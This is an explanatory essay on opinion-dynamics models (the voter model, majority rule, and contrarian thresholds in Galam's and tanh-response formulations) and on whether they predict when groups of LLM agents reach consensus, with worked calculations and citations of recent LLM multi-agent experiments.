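# Do majority-vote models with contrarians predict when groups of LLM agents reach consensus?

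## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Opinion dynamics is the study of how members of a group change one another's opinions. Physicists have worked on it for more than fifty years, mostly with simple models in which each member, or agent, holds one of two opinions and revises it after seeing what others hold. In the simplest models every agent imitates the others, and the group ends up unanimous. In other models a few agents adopt the opposite of the opinion they see, and the group may stay divided or keep changing. Since 2024 researchers have applied such models to agents that run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.

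In an early experiment of this sort, described in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) took 50 agents running on the same LLM and started half on option A and half on option B. The options were just letters, and neither was better than the other. A program picked an agent at random, showed it the other 49 agents under random names with their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The answer replaced the agent's old position, and the program picked again. The agent did not see its own current position or remember earlier turns. The prompt called the other agents "friends" but did not ask for agreement, and ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* points out that there was no right answer and no reward for agreeing.

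After 500 updates, an average of ten per agent, the result depended on the LLM. Groups running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo were unanimous in all 20 runs. Groups running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never reached unanimity, and their balance of opinion fluctuated erratically. Llama 3 70B groups drifted towards unanimity but did not reach it within the 500 updates. The same procedure and instructions can therefore produce quite different outcomes, which still needs explaining even though these models date from 2023 and 2024 and much stronger ones have replaced them.

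### Why the outcome matters

People already use groups of LLM agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) reviews research which found that two agents debating a question get more facts right than one alone, and that groups of tens of agents can develop social conventions. Suppose someone runs a debate among a group of agents and takes the final majority as the answer. If the agents agree early, further rounds cost money and add nothing. If they stay split, the operator needs some other way to decide. If they keep changing, the answer depends on when the operator stops the debate.

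Agreement can be useful or harmful. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia count a shared arbitrary choice as a benefit when no option is better than another, because it makes the agents predictable to each other. They also note that trading bots can crash a market by all doing the same thing at once. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), debates between agents converged on a biased consensus, especially when the LLM's sampling had little randomness. The agents favoured technology shares when debating investment recommendations, and GPT-4's own answers when judging the quality of LLM answers.

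A group can also agree on an option its members would not have chosen from an even split. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran groups of 50 agents on Google's Gemma 3 27B with the options "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split consistently moved to the first option. When 45 of the 50 agents started on the second, almost every run ended there. An observer who saw only that final agreement would learn where the group had started but little about what the LLM tends to favour.

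### Agents, states and the order of updates

The basic quantity is the collective opinion, m. It is the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group:

m = (N_A − N_B) / N

If 35 of 50 agents choose A and 15 choose B, m is 0.4. It is +1 if all choose A, −1 if all choose B, and 0 if they split evenly. When one agent changes sides, m changes by 2/N, which is 0.04 in a group of 50.

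A conformist tends to adopt the majority position it sees. A contrarian adopts the opposite of the majority position it sees, so it changes sides when the majority does. A stubborn agent states one position and never changes it. An independent choice is an update made at random, regardless of what others say. The table shows how clear-cut examples of each would respond to two different lists.

| | List with 30 for A, 19 for B | List with 19 for A, 30 for B |
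|---|---|---|
| Conformist | A | B |
| Contrarian | B | A |
| Stubborn agent on B | B | B |
| Independent choice | coin toss | coin toss |

An agent that replies B to a list dominated by A could be a contrarian, a stubborn supporter of B, or an agent that chose B at random. To find out which it is, an experimenter has to vary the list and repeat the question. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the physics literature, class both stubbornness and random change as independence, because neither responds to other people's opinions. But random choices pull a group towards an even split, while a stubborn agent pulls it towards one option.

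Contrarians come in two forms. If the share of contrarians, a, is 0.1 in a group of 50, either five particular agents always oppose the majority (fixed contrarians) or each of the 50 agents opposes the majority in one update out of ten (occasional contrarians). Physicists call the fixed arrangement "quenched" and the occasional one "annealed". The review by Starnini and colleagues includes models in which changing only the type of contrarian changes whether order disappears gradually or all at once as the share rises, so a description of an experiment as having "10% contrarians" is incomplete without the type.

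An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave. The standard example is unanimity in the voter model, where an agent updates its opinion by copying a randomly chosen agent. Once all agents hold opinion A, none can switch to B because there is no B left to copy. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) analyses a simplified model of LLM agents exchanging messages. It shows that if a listener completely replaces its view with the message it receives, opinions change as in the voter model and the group is certain to reach unanimity in finite time.

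If an agent surrounded by A has even a small chance of answering B, unanimity is no longer absorbing. It can still last very long, because a lone dissenter is usually outvoted at its next turn and only an unlikely run of dissent turns the whole group. A state that is very long-lived but not permanent in this way is called metastable. The LLM example is the Gemma groups that stayed on the option they would not reach from an even start. Lock-in means reaching a uniform consensus that lasts either forever or for a time that grows exponentially with the size of the group.

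A finite run cannot show whether a group would stay in consensus forever or only for a very long time. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia stop each run as soon as all agents agree, or when time runs out. Their unanimous groups therefore show that agents can reach consensus, but estimating how long they would stay there requires the model or a longer experiment.

The order of updates also needs to be specified. Under asynchronous updating, one agent revises at a time, as in the 50-agent experiment. Under synchronous updating, all agents revise at once, as in a debate where everybody reads the last round's answers before replying. AlphaGalileo's press release about the experiment, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, describes the agents as deciding "in parallel", which would be synchronous updating. The distinction matters, as a small calculation shows.

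Suppose a group of 50 strict contrarians starts with 30 on A and 20 on B. If all revise at once, every agent sees a majority for A, so all 50 answer B. In the next round they all see B and answer A, and the group keeps alternating forever. If they instead revise one at a time, agents on A switch to B until the group reaches 25–25, and then no one switches. An agent on A now sees 24 others on A and 25 on B, so it is already in the minority, and the same is true of each agent on B. The same agents following the same rule can therefore alternate forever or settle at an even split, depending only on whether they revise together or one at a time.

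### What counts as consensus, and what counts as oscillation

Consensus can refer to at least three situations, and a prediction that is right for one can be wrong for another. The strictest is unanimity, where every agent chooses the same option and m is +1 or −1. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia call a group coordinated only if it is unanimous, so they count a 49–1 vote as a split.

A looser form of consensus is agreement among the conformists, with fixed contrarians opposing them. If a group of 50 includes five strict contrarians and the conformists settle on A, the contrarians always answer B and m stays at 0.8. No agent has a reason to switch, so the group will never reach consensus by the strict standard, even though all the conformists agree.

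In a persistent majority, one option keeps a clear lead even though agents keep switching in both directions. If occasional contrarians replace the five fixed ones at the same rate of 0.1, each update yields A with probability 0.9, and m again hovers around 0.8. The dissenters are now different agents from one moment to the next, a difference that shows up only when one follows individual agents. How large a lead counts as "clear" is a convention. Starnini and colleagues note that studies of real societies never require everyone to hold exactly the same opinion, only opinions that are similar enough by some chosen measure.

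"Oscillation" is at least as ambiguous. In its weakest sense, it means that the group fluctuates around an even split. Fifty agents that repeatedly toss coins will typically stray three or four agents from 25–25, with no regular rhythm, and a graph of m over time will go up and down by chance alone.

In rare switching between two opposite majorities, the group stays close to unanimity on A for a long time, crosses over fairly quickly, and then stays close to unanimity on B for a long time. Starnini and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated voter model of 500 agents that also occasionally change their minds spontaneously. At a spontaneous rate of 1 in 2,000 per agent per unit of time, the group is nearly always close to one consensus or the other, with occasional switches. At 1 in 50, the group stops switching and hovers around an even split. The shift between these two behaviors comes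 where the rate multiplied by the number of agents equals one, so a larger group needs a lower rate to show switching.

Of these, only regular alternation is oscillation in the ordinary sense. For example, when the 50 contrarians all revise at the same time, the majority reverses every round, so anyone who knows this round's result can predict the next.

If neither option has an advantage, the long-run average of m is zero in all these cases, so it can't distinguish them. A histogram of m has one peak in the middle when the group fluctuates around an even split, and two peaks near the ends when it switches or alternates between majorities. The waiting times between reversals distinguish switching from alternation, because they are irregular when chance causes the switching and constant when the alternation is regular.

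### Where the models come from

Three families of models supply most of the theory. The voter model began in 1973 as a model of spatial conflict, and mathematicians took it up in 1975. In the majority-rule model, which Serge Galam developed from his work on hierarchical elections in the 1980s, all members of a discussion group adopt the position of the group's majority. The majority-vote model, which de Oliveira introduced into physics in 1992, updates one agent at a time. The agent takes the majority position among its neighbours with a fixed probability and the minority position otherwise, so it sometimes acts as a contrarian, a term Galam brought into the field in 2004. Researchers began fitting models of this general kind to LLM agents in 2024.

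### Two tests

We need to ask two questions about each of these models. Does it describe how one LLM agent updates its opinion, and does it then predict when a group of them reaches consensus?

To answer the first question, an experimenter shows an agent many lists with different balances of opinion and records how often it picks A for each balance. This gives the response curve P(m), the probability that an agent picks option A when the collective opinion is m. In the voter model, the curve is a straight line, P(m) = (1 + m)/2, because an agent that copies a random agent picks A with probability equal to A's share of the group. In the majority-vote model with occasional contrarians, the curve is a step, with P(m) = a when B leads and P(m) = 1 − a when A leads. If an LLM's measured curve resembles neither, then neither model correctly describes how the agent updates its opinion, regardless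 of how the group behaves.

The second test is to calculate from the measured curve what a group of such agents should do, then compare this with a real run. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues fitted response curves for nine LLMs and 100 pairs of opinions, and calculated from the fits which groups could stay stuck on the option they were biased against. They then started groups almost entirely on that option. The calculated boundary separated the groups that stayed there from those that switched to the one they favoured. For models with contrarians, the corresponding prediction would be the contrarian threshold, a_c, which is the share of contrarians above which no stable majority survives.

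In experiments like these, passing the second test is less impressive than it may seem. The agents are identical, remember nothing and see everybody, so the probability of each next step depends almost entirely on the current count of opinions. With an exact response curve, one could therefore calculate how likely each group outcome is. The remaining source of error is the fit, which can be wrong in ways barely visible on a graph. For example, the curve looks the same whether an agent facing 49 supporters of A answers B once in a hundred times or once in ten thousand, but unanimity in a group of 50 typically breaks after two updates per agent in the first case and two hundred in the second.

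The second test becomes harder once agents exchange arguments or hear from only some of the others. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp et al., 2026) compares LLM agents that send each other written messages over various networks with the DeGroot model, a classical model in which each agent repeatedly averages the opinions it hears. The agents typically reached consensus, and their disagreement shrank at a rate closely related to the one that classical theory derives from the network. But the opinion they settled on depended strongly on the subject and the LLM's own biases, and hardly at all on their starting opinions, whereas the DeGroot model predicts a weighted average of those starting opinions. A model can therefore be right that a group will agree, and roughly right about how fast, while being wrong about how its members revise their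 opinions.

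## Why voter and majority-rule models end in unanimity

Starnini and colleagues divide models in which every agent imitates the others into two types, according to whether the group becomes unanimous by chance or by a steady drift. In the first type, whose standard example is the voter model, the average opinion has no tendency to move either way, and it wanders at random until everyone happens to agree. In the second, whose standard example is majority rule, each update tends to enlarge whichever majority exists, so the group reaches agreement quickly.

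### Copying one agent at random

Clifford and Sudbury introduced the voter model in 1973, and Holley and Liggett arrived at it independently in *Ergodic Theorems for Weakly Interacting Infinite Systems and the Voter Model* (1975). In this model, a randomly picked agent copies another.

Suppose a share p of the group holds A. The number of A supporters rises by one if the picked agent holds B and copies an A, which happens with probability (1 − p)p. It falls by one if the picked agent holds A and copies a B, which happens with probability p(1 − p). The two probabilities are equal for any p, so the expected change is zero even when A leads 45 to 5.

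*Reality Inspired Voter Models* (Redner, 2018) shows that the lack of drift is enough to determine the probability of each outcome. Averaged over many runs, m stays at its starting value. Every run ends at +1 or −1, so if E is the probability of ending at +1, the average final m is E − (1 − E) = 2E − 1. Setting this equal to the starting m gives E = (1 + m)/2, which is A's initial share. A group that starts with 35 agents on A and 15 on B therefore becomes unanimous for A in 70% of runs and for B in the other 30%.

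The same result follows from Holley and Liggett's method of tracing opinions backwards in time. Each agent copied its opinion from another agent, which had earlier copied it from another. Far enough back, these chains merge until they all lead to a single agent at the start. If every agent can copy every other, each is equally likely to be that common source, so the chance that the source held A is A's initial share.

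Chance is slow, however. If time counts the average number of updates per agent, Redner's formula for the mean time to unanimity is

T = −N [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

From an even split, this comes to about 0.69N updates per agent, or 35 in a group of 50 and 693 in a group of 1,000. With a single dissenter among 50, consensus still takes about five updates per agent on average, because the dissenting opinion sometimes spreads before it dies out.

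The level of disagreement in a voter-model group also gives little warning that unanimity is near. Castellano, Loreto and colleagues, in *Comparison of voter and Glauber ordering dynamics on networks*, looked only at runs that had not yet reached unanimity. Half of all pairs of agents disagree at the start, and in these runs the share falls to a third and then stays there.

A voter-model group of 50 would become unanimous within ten updates per agent in fewer than one run in ten. In the 50-agent experiment, the Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo groups did so in all 20 runs, so their agents must have responded to the majority more strongly than they would have by copying a random name from the list.

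### Majority rule in groups of three

Galam's *Contrarian Deterministic Effect* describes a version of majority rule in which the whole population divides at random into groups of three. All three members of each group adopt the opinion that at least two of them hold. The population then reshuffles into new groups and repeats the process.

To get the share of A supporters after one round, add up the ways in which a group can have a majority for A. All three members hold A with probability p³. Two hold A and one holds B with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any of the three could be the odd one out. So the new share is

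p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

The share stops changing when p′ = p, which rearranges to p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0. The solutions, called fixed points, are 0 (everyone on B), 1/2 (an even split) and 1 (everyone on A).

The even split is an unstable fixed point, so a small lead for either side grows from round to round. If A starts with 45% support, successive rounds take it to 43%, 39%, 34%, 26%, 17%, 8%, 2% and, in the eighth round, less than 0.1%. In the first round, about 41 of every 100 groups of three contain two B supporters and one A supporter, who switches to B. Only about 33 contain two A supporters and one B supporter, who switches to A. Among the 300 members of these groups, A has a net loss of seven or eight supporters, so it starts the next round further behind.

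Galam (2026), in *Contrarian Majority Dynamics*, shows that the same equation holds if only one member of each group updates. He also objects to the common description of the equation as an approximation. The equation assumes that every group is a random draw from the population, which is true in this model because reshuffling removes any trace of who has talked to whom. This assumption does not hold for agents that keep the same neighbours, as we'll see below.

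In the equation, the initial minority always loses, but in a finite group it can win by chance. Krapivsky and Redner's *Dynamics of Majority Rule in Two-State Interacting Spins Systems* calculates how often this happens in a model that updates one group of three at a time. If n of N agents start on A, the probability that everyone ends on A equals the chance of getting at most n − 2 heads in N − 3 tosses of a fair coin. An option that starts with 45% support wins about 16% of the time in a population of 100 and less than 0.1% of the time in a population of 1,000. In the voter model, it would win 45% of the time in both.

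Groups of even size can tie, and the tie-breaking rule strongly affects the outcome. In Galam (2008), *Sociophysics and the Forming of Public Opinion*, groups of four that always resolve ties in favour of the status quo will reject a reform unless more than 77% of the population supports it at the start. In pairs that resolve ties by a coin toss, the average opinion doesn't change, as in the voter model. Ties did not arise in the LLM experiment because each agent in a group of 50 sees 49 others, but they would arise in a group of 51.

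### How long agreement takes

Krapivsky and Redner found that under majority rule, a group of N agents takes about 2 ln N updates per agent to reach unanimity from an even split, and about ln N from a clear majority. These formulas are for large groups, but they give a fair idea of how much faster majority rule is than the voter model. Starting from an even split, 1,000 agents would need about 14 updates each under majority rule, against 693 under the voter model. A million agents would need about 28, against nearly 700,000.

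The factor of two arises because an evenly split group goes through two stages, and a group that starts with a clear majority skips the first. In the first stage, chance opens a small lead, typically of the order of the square root of N, which then grows exponentially and takes a time of about ln N to become a large majority. In the second, the remaining minority shrinks exponentially, and it takes about ln N again to get down to the last dissenter.

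In practice, group size matters a lot if agents copy individuals but hardly at all if they follow majorities. This assumes that agents behave the same way as the group grows, which has to be tested.

### The slope test

LLM agents need not follow either rule exactly. For most of the LLMs they tested, De Marzo and colleagues found that a smooth S-shaped response curve fits well:

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

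Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from −1 to +1 and is steepest at zero. The majority force, β, sets how steep the curve is. At β = 0 the agent picks either position with equal probability, and as β becomes very large it adopts the majority position even when the majority is slim. If 60% of the others support A, an agent with β = 1 picks A 60% of the time and an agent with β = 3 picks it 77% of the time. The same formula appears in the Curie–Weiss model, a simple model of a magnet in which every atom interacts with every other and β is the inverse of the temperature.

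Whether a majority grows from an even split depends on one number that we can read off the curve. Count A as +1 and B as −1. An agent that updates when the collective opinion is m will then hold, on average, the opinion

F(m) = P(m) − [1 − P(m)] = 2P(m) − 1

A randomly picked agent holds opinion m on average before it updates. So each update changes the collective opinion by [F(m) − m]/N on average, and a lead for A grows if F(m) is larger than m. For a very small lead, F(m) is close to m times the slope of F at zero, so the lead grows if this slope is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

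For the tanh curve, F(m) = tanh(βm), which has slope β at zero, so a majority forms if β is above 1. (The slope of P itself is β/2, so on a plot of the raw response curve the condition is a slope above ½.) In the voter model, F(m) = m, so the slope is 1 and there is no drift. For majority rule in groups of three, rewriting the equation for p′ in terms of m gives F(m) = (3m − m³)/2, which has a slope of 1.5 at zero. This matches the series above, in which A's shortfall from 50% grows from 5 points to 7.5 in the first round.

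The slope shows only that a majority forms. The majority stops growing when its lead, m, satisfies m = tanh(βm), which may be well short of unanimity. The table gives the lead at that point and the chance, 1/(1 + e^(2β)), that an agent disagrees when all the others agree.

| β | Lead at which a large group settles | Chance of dissent from a unanimous group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 17% |
| 1.2 | 0.66 | 8% |
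| 1.5 | 0.86 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.25% |

The lead grows continuously from zero as β passes 1, but it grows fast. At β = 1.01 it is already about 0.17.

The test looks only at what happens near an even split. This is enough for the tanh curve, because the curve gets flatter as the majority grows. But an agent might toss a coin unless at least 70% of the others agree, and then always follow them. Its slope at an even split is 0, so a large group of these agents that starts evenly split will stay close to an even split for a very long time. If the same group starts with 80% on one option, it will become unanimous. Measuring only the slope would miss this, so it's worth measuring the whole curve.

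### When unanimity is permanent

Unanimity is absorbing only if an agent never deviates from a unanimous group, so P(1) must be exactly 1 and P(−1) exactly 0. The voter model and majority rule meet this condition, but the tanh curve does not quite meet it at any finite β.

How much this matters depends on the size of the group. If each agent dissents from a unanimous group with probability of about e^(−2β), a group of N agents near unanimity will contain about N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. This number is less than one if β is above ½ ln N, the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive for full coordination. The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above the threshold, the time to reach unanimity grows only as ln N. If β is between 1 and the threshold, the group settles into a majority with some dissenters and becomes unanimous only through a rare fluctuation. The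 average wait for that fluctuation grows exponentially with N.

Majority and unanimity have different thresholds. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues from the slope test that a fixed β cannot explain why LLM agents stop agreeing beyond some critical group size. If β is above 1, a majority persists in a group of any size, so a limit can exist only if β falls below 1 as the group grows. This is correct for a persistent majority, but unanimity can break down even at a fixed β. With β fixed at 2, about 98% of agents would agree in a group of any size, yet complete agreement would become increasingly rare beyond about 55 agents. De Marzo and colleagues define the critical size by unanimity, so their limit is a different quantity from the one in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, even though both papers call the outcome coordination or consensus.

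Losing unanimity is also much less serious than losing the majority. The majority is metastable, so it can reverse, but at β = 1.5 every 50 agents added make the average wait for a reversal roughly 300 times longer. No one will see a reversal in a group of a few hundred agents.

Unanimity can also be absorbing in a group that practically never reaches it. Redner describes a "vacillating" voter that consults two others and changes its opinion if either of them disagrees with it. It never leaves a unanimous group, since no one disagrees. But in a divided group, members of the majority keep switching to the minority opinion, and the slope of the averaged update at an even split is only ½. The group therefore hovers around an even split, and the time to reach unanimity grows exponentially with group size. So even if every agent always gives in to unanimous pressure, that does not guarantee that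 the group will agree.

### How a sparse network can freeze a split

In the models so far, any agent can meet or see any other. If agents hear only from a few fixed neighbours, majority rule can fail to produce unanimity even when no agent is a contrarian or chooses at random.

Suppose one team of four agents is entirely on A and another is entirely on B, and each agent hears from its three teammates and one member of the other team. Under majority rule no one ever switches, because three of each agent's four neighbours agree with it. Under the voter model the same network would reach unanimity, because an agent sometimes copies the outsider. *Absorbing states of zero-temperature Glauber dynamics in random networks* (2011) attributes this kind of trapping to a lack of noise and the limited range of interaction. Some randomness can therefore help a group agree, but too much prevents any majority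 from forming.

The split doesn't need tidy teams. Castellano and colleagues simulated majority updating, one agent at a time, on networks with randomly placed links. Some runs reached unanimity and others stayed mixed forever. One might expect the mixed runs to consist of a large majority and a few isolated pockets of dissent, but they contained two camps of roughly equal size with many links between them. Agents whose neighbours were tied kept switching back and forth without bringing the group any closer to agreement. (If all agents update at once, majority rule can also make a network blink between two patterns, which a later section explains.)

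How often majority updating gets stuck before full agreement depends on the size of the group, in a way that theory does not fully explain. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) cites a proof by Häggström that majority updating never reaches full agreement on an infinite random network with a finite average number of links per agent. But Castellano and colleagues found that in networks of realistic size the probability of getting stuck was often far below one, and that it rose, fell, then rose again as the network grew. The infinite case is therefore a poor guide to a team of 50 agents. When some LLM groups in the 50-agent experiment failed to agree, the cause must have been how the agents responded to the list, not a frozen network, since every agent saw all the others.

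The outcome also depends on the exact form of majority rule. On a square grid, about a third of large systems that update one agent at a time freeze with both opinions present. *Majority Rule Dynamics in Finite Dimensions* reports that unanimity is the only possible final state if a whole neighbourhood adopts its majority opinion together. An agent in the majority among its own neighbours can still be outvoted in a group centred on one of them, so the boundary between two camps keeps moving. Reaching unanimity can take a long time, though. Krapivsky and Redner found that some runs on a grid formed two broad stripes of opposite opinion, which broke up very slowly.

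A network can also change which opinion wins. In the voter model, A's chance of winning equals its initial share only if agents are equally well connected. Redner gives the extreme example of a star, where one central agent is linked to all the others and they are linked only to it. If the central agent holds A and all the others hold B, A wins half the time, however many others there are.

Agents that can reach everyone may still deadlock in a similar way if they mostly ignore those of another class. *Divergence and Consensus in Majority Rule* (Krapivsky and Redner, 2021) models a population with two classes. A group of three from the same class adopts its majority opinion, but a mixed group does so only with a fixed probability. If this probability is above 1/9, or about 11%, the population reaches unanimity in a time that grows logarithmically with its size. Below 1/9, the two classes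 can settle on opposite opinions, and the time to escape grows exponentially with population size. Chance can determine whether the population gets stuck this way. In two simulated runs with 80 agents and a probability of 3%, each class started evenly split between the two opinions. One run quickly became unanimous, while the other was caught in the polarised state before eventually reaching agreement.

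## How many contrarians it takes to remove a stable majority

In the models so far, every agent imitates someone. Contrarians shrink the majority, and no stable majority remains once their share of the group exceeds the contrarian threshold, a_c. This threshold is zero if the other agents copy individuals. If the other agents follow majorities, it can be anywhere up to one half, depending mainly on how strongly they respond to a small lead.

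### Contrarians in groups of three

Galam adds contrarians to majority rule in groups of three. Once each group has adopted its majority opinion, a share a of the agents switch to the opposite one, whichever that is. Galam, in *From 2000 Bush-Gore to 2006 Italian elections*, specifies that any agent may do this in any round, so these are occasional contrarians. (The next section compares them with fixed ones.)

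Suppose a share p of the population supports A at the start of a round. Majority rule puts a share 3p² − 2p³ on A, as we saw in the previous section. Of these agents, a share 1 − a stay on A. Of the agents whose groups chose B, a share a switch to A. Adding the two gives

p′ = (1 − a)(3p² − 2p³) + a[1 − (3p² − 2p³)] = (1 − 2a)(3p² − 2p³) + a

The factor 1 − 2a appears because each contrarian cancels one conformist. With 10 contrarians among 100 agents, 90 pull towards the majority and 10 pull away from it, which leaves a net pull of 80.

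Unanimity is no longer an absorbing state for any a above zero, though a majority may still last. If everyone supports A, then p = 1 and the equation gives p′ = 1 − a. In a group of 50 with a = 0.1, the chance that nobody dissents in the round after a unanimous one is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

It is easier to answer in terms of the collective opinion, m. The same equation then reads

m′ = (1 − 2a)(3m − m³)/2

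The lead stops changing if m = 0, or if m² = (1 − 6a)/(1 − 2a). The second solution is a stable majority, and it exists only if a is below 1/6, or about 17%. As a approaches 1/6, the majority shrinks to nothing, slowly at first and then fast. It stands at 94% with 5% contrarians, 69% with 15% and 62% with 16%. Beyond 1/6 the only resting point is an even split, and the population moves towards it from any start. (If more than 5/6 are contrarians, the majority alternates from round to round, which a later section takes up.)

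When a = 0.10, m² = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so m is 0.71 and the population settles at 85% against 15%. The minority is larger than the 10% who are contrarians because it includes some conformists. When 15% of the population holds the minority opinion, about 6% of the groups of three happen to have a majority for it, and the conformists in those groups adopt it.

Contrarians also slow convergence. With 10% contrarians, support for A falls from 45% to 44%, 43%, 42%, 40% and 38% in successive rounds, and takes 17 rounds to reach 15%. Without contrarians, it reached zero in eight. A small lead grows by a factor of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 per round instead of 1.5. Convergence is also slower near the resting point, where support covers only 40% of the remaining distance in each round. Without contrarians, a minority of 2% shrinks to about 0.1% in a single round.

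When a = 0.20, the growth factor is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a small lead shrinks by a tenth each round. Even a population that starts out unanimous loses its majority. Support for A falls from 100% to 80%, 74%, 70%, 67% and 65% over the first five rounds, and drops below 51% in the thirtieth. After ten rounds it is still 58%, which an observer might well mistake for a stable majority.

In a small group, chance makes the threshold even harder to detect. Suppose 50 agents revise their opinions one at a time. Each adopts the majority view among three randomly drawn opinions, except that one time in five it adopts the opposite. Because 20% is above the threshold, the most likely split is 25–25. But the pull back toward an even split is so weak that the group is typically eight agents away from it, at 33–17, compared with three or four if the agents tossed coins. A single count of 33–17 in such a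 group is therefore poor evidence of a lasting majority.

Galam proposed the model to explain near-tied elections and concluded that contrarian voters had made the close results in the United States in 2000 and Germany in 2002 inevitable. Galam later counted two more elections as confirmation, including the Italian one of 2006, which Romano Prodi's coalition won by 24,755 votes out of more than 38 million. These elections are a weak test of the model. Galam did not measure the share of contrarians among the voters, close votes can have many other causes, and Galam attributed George W. Bush's clearer win over John Kerry to a bin Laden videotape released days before the vote. Testing the threshold requires a population in which researchers can set or measure the contrarian share a.

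### Larger groups

The threshold for other group sizes follows from the slope test. Let s be the slope of the conformists' average response at an even split, which is 1.5 for groups of three. Contrarians multiply it by 1 − 2a, so a majority can grow from an even split only if (1 − 2a)s is above 1. Solving for a gives

a_c = ½(1 − 1/s)

For groups of an odd size k, Galam's general formula amounts to this expression with

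s = (½)^(k−1) × Σ (2i − k) C(k, i), summed from i = (k + 1)/2 to k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of k. For k = 5 the sum is 1 × 10 + 3 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 30, so s = 30/16 = 1.875 and a_c = 0.233.

| Group size | Slope without contrarians | Contrarian threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 0.233 |
| 7 | 2.19 | 0.271 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 0.297 |

Galam's 2003 preprint gives the threshold for groups of five as 0.33, and the paper on the Italian elections repeats that figure. It is probably a misprint for 0.23, because the formula in both papers gives 0.233. The formula also makes the threshold rise with group size, but 0.33 would be higher than the threshold for groups of nine.

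Larger groups tolerate more contrarians because a larger sample reflects a small lead in the population more reliably. Groups of 49 drawn from a very large population would have a threshold of 0.41, and the threshold approaches one half as groups grow. Adding a member does not always raise it, though. Galam (2024), in *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics*, shows that groups of four that settle ties by a coin toss obey the same equation as groups of three.

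### The threshold for an S-shaped response curve

LLM agents that see a list of the whole group need a separate calculation, based on the tanh curve that fits most of their responses.

Count A as +1 and B as −1 again. A conformist's average answer is tanh(βm). Suppose a contrarian responds just as strongly in the opposite direction, so that its average answer is −tanh(βm). The average over all agents is then (1 − a)tanh(βm) − a tanh(βm), and the lead settles where

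m = (1 − 2a)tanh(βm)

The right-hand side has a slope of (1 − 2a)β at an even split. Setting it equal to 1 gives

a_c = ½(1 − 1/β)

The table shows the threshold and the lead at which a large group settles for several shares of contrarians.

| β | a_c | Lead at a = 0 | Lead at a = 0.1 | Lead at a = 0.2 | Lead at a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.167 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0 |
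| 3.75 | 0.367 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

In a group of 50, these thresholds are about 8, 12 and 18 contrarians. If β is below 1, the formula gives a negative number because there is no majority to remove.

Agents with β = 1.5 have the same threshold as groups of three because their slopes are equal. With 10% contrarians, however, their lead is only 0.53, compared with 0.71 for groups of three. The leads differ because the size of the majority depends on the whole curve, not just on the slope, which determines when the majority disappears.

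The formula also assumes that contrarians are exactly as responsive as conformists. Suppose the conformists have β = 2, but the contrarians always oppose the majority, however slim it is. In a large group, a majority then survives only up to about 16% contrarians instead of 25%. The majority's lead also falls abruptly rather than gradually, from about 0.38 just below the threshold to zero above it. At lower shares of contrarians, the group can settle into either an even split or a majority, depending on where it starts.

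The formula makes the opposite error for the agents from the previous section that toss a coin unless at least 70% of the others agree. It predicts no stable majority even without contrarians, but a large existing majority can survive them. With a share a of contrarians, the majority's lead settles at 1 − 2a, which stays above the 0.4 needed for 70% agreement as long as a is below 0.3. The formula for a_c therefore applies only if the curve is smooth and gets flatter as the majority grows, and if the contrarians mirror the conformists.

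### Why copying individuals leaves no stable majority

In the voter model the slope is exactly 1, so the threshold is zero. Groups of two that settle ties by a coin toss behave the same way. Galam derives p′ = (1 − 2a)p + a for them, so the lead is multiplied by 1 − 2a each round. With 10% contrarians, it loses a fifth of its size each round.

For the voter model itself, Pradhan, Mullick and Sen (2025), in *Analysing contrarian behaviour using nonlinear biased q-voter model*, give the equation

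df/dt = a(1 − 2f)

where f is the share of agents on A and t counts updates per agent. Since copying causes no drift, only the contrarians change f on average, and they always push it towards one half. The lead shrinks as e^(−2at), which can be slow. With one contrarian in 50 agents, it takes 25 updates per agent to fall to about 37% of its starting value, so a run of ten updates per agent might not reveal that the majority is on its way out.

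In these models, a contrarian could respond differently to other contrarians than to conformists. *Voter models with contrarian agents* (Masuda, 2013) analyses three versions with fixed contrarians, and conformists copy anybody in all three. The last column below gives the number of updates per agent it takes for a lead to fall to 37% of its initial value, calculated from Masuda's equations for a population with 10% contrarians.

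| Model | Contrarians' response to conformists | Contrarians' response to each other | Updates per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | oppose | copy | 4 |
| 2 | copy | oppose | 59 |
| 3 | oppose | oppose | 5 |

All three models end at an even split for any share of contrarians, so none has a threshold. Model 2 gets there much more slowly because its contrarians oppose only one another. If they are rare, they seldom meet, and the majority shrinks at a rate proportional to the square of their share. The balance of opinion also fluctuates more in model 2. In a population of 10,000 with 500 contrarians, the share of conformists on A typically differs from one half by 1.7 percentage points in models 1 and 3, and by 7.4 points in model 2. Masuda's simulations match these predictions when there are enough contrarians.

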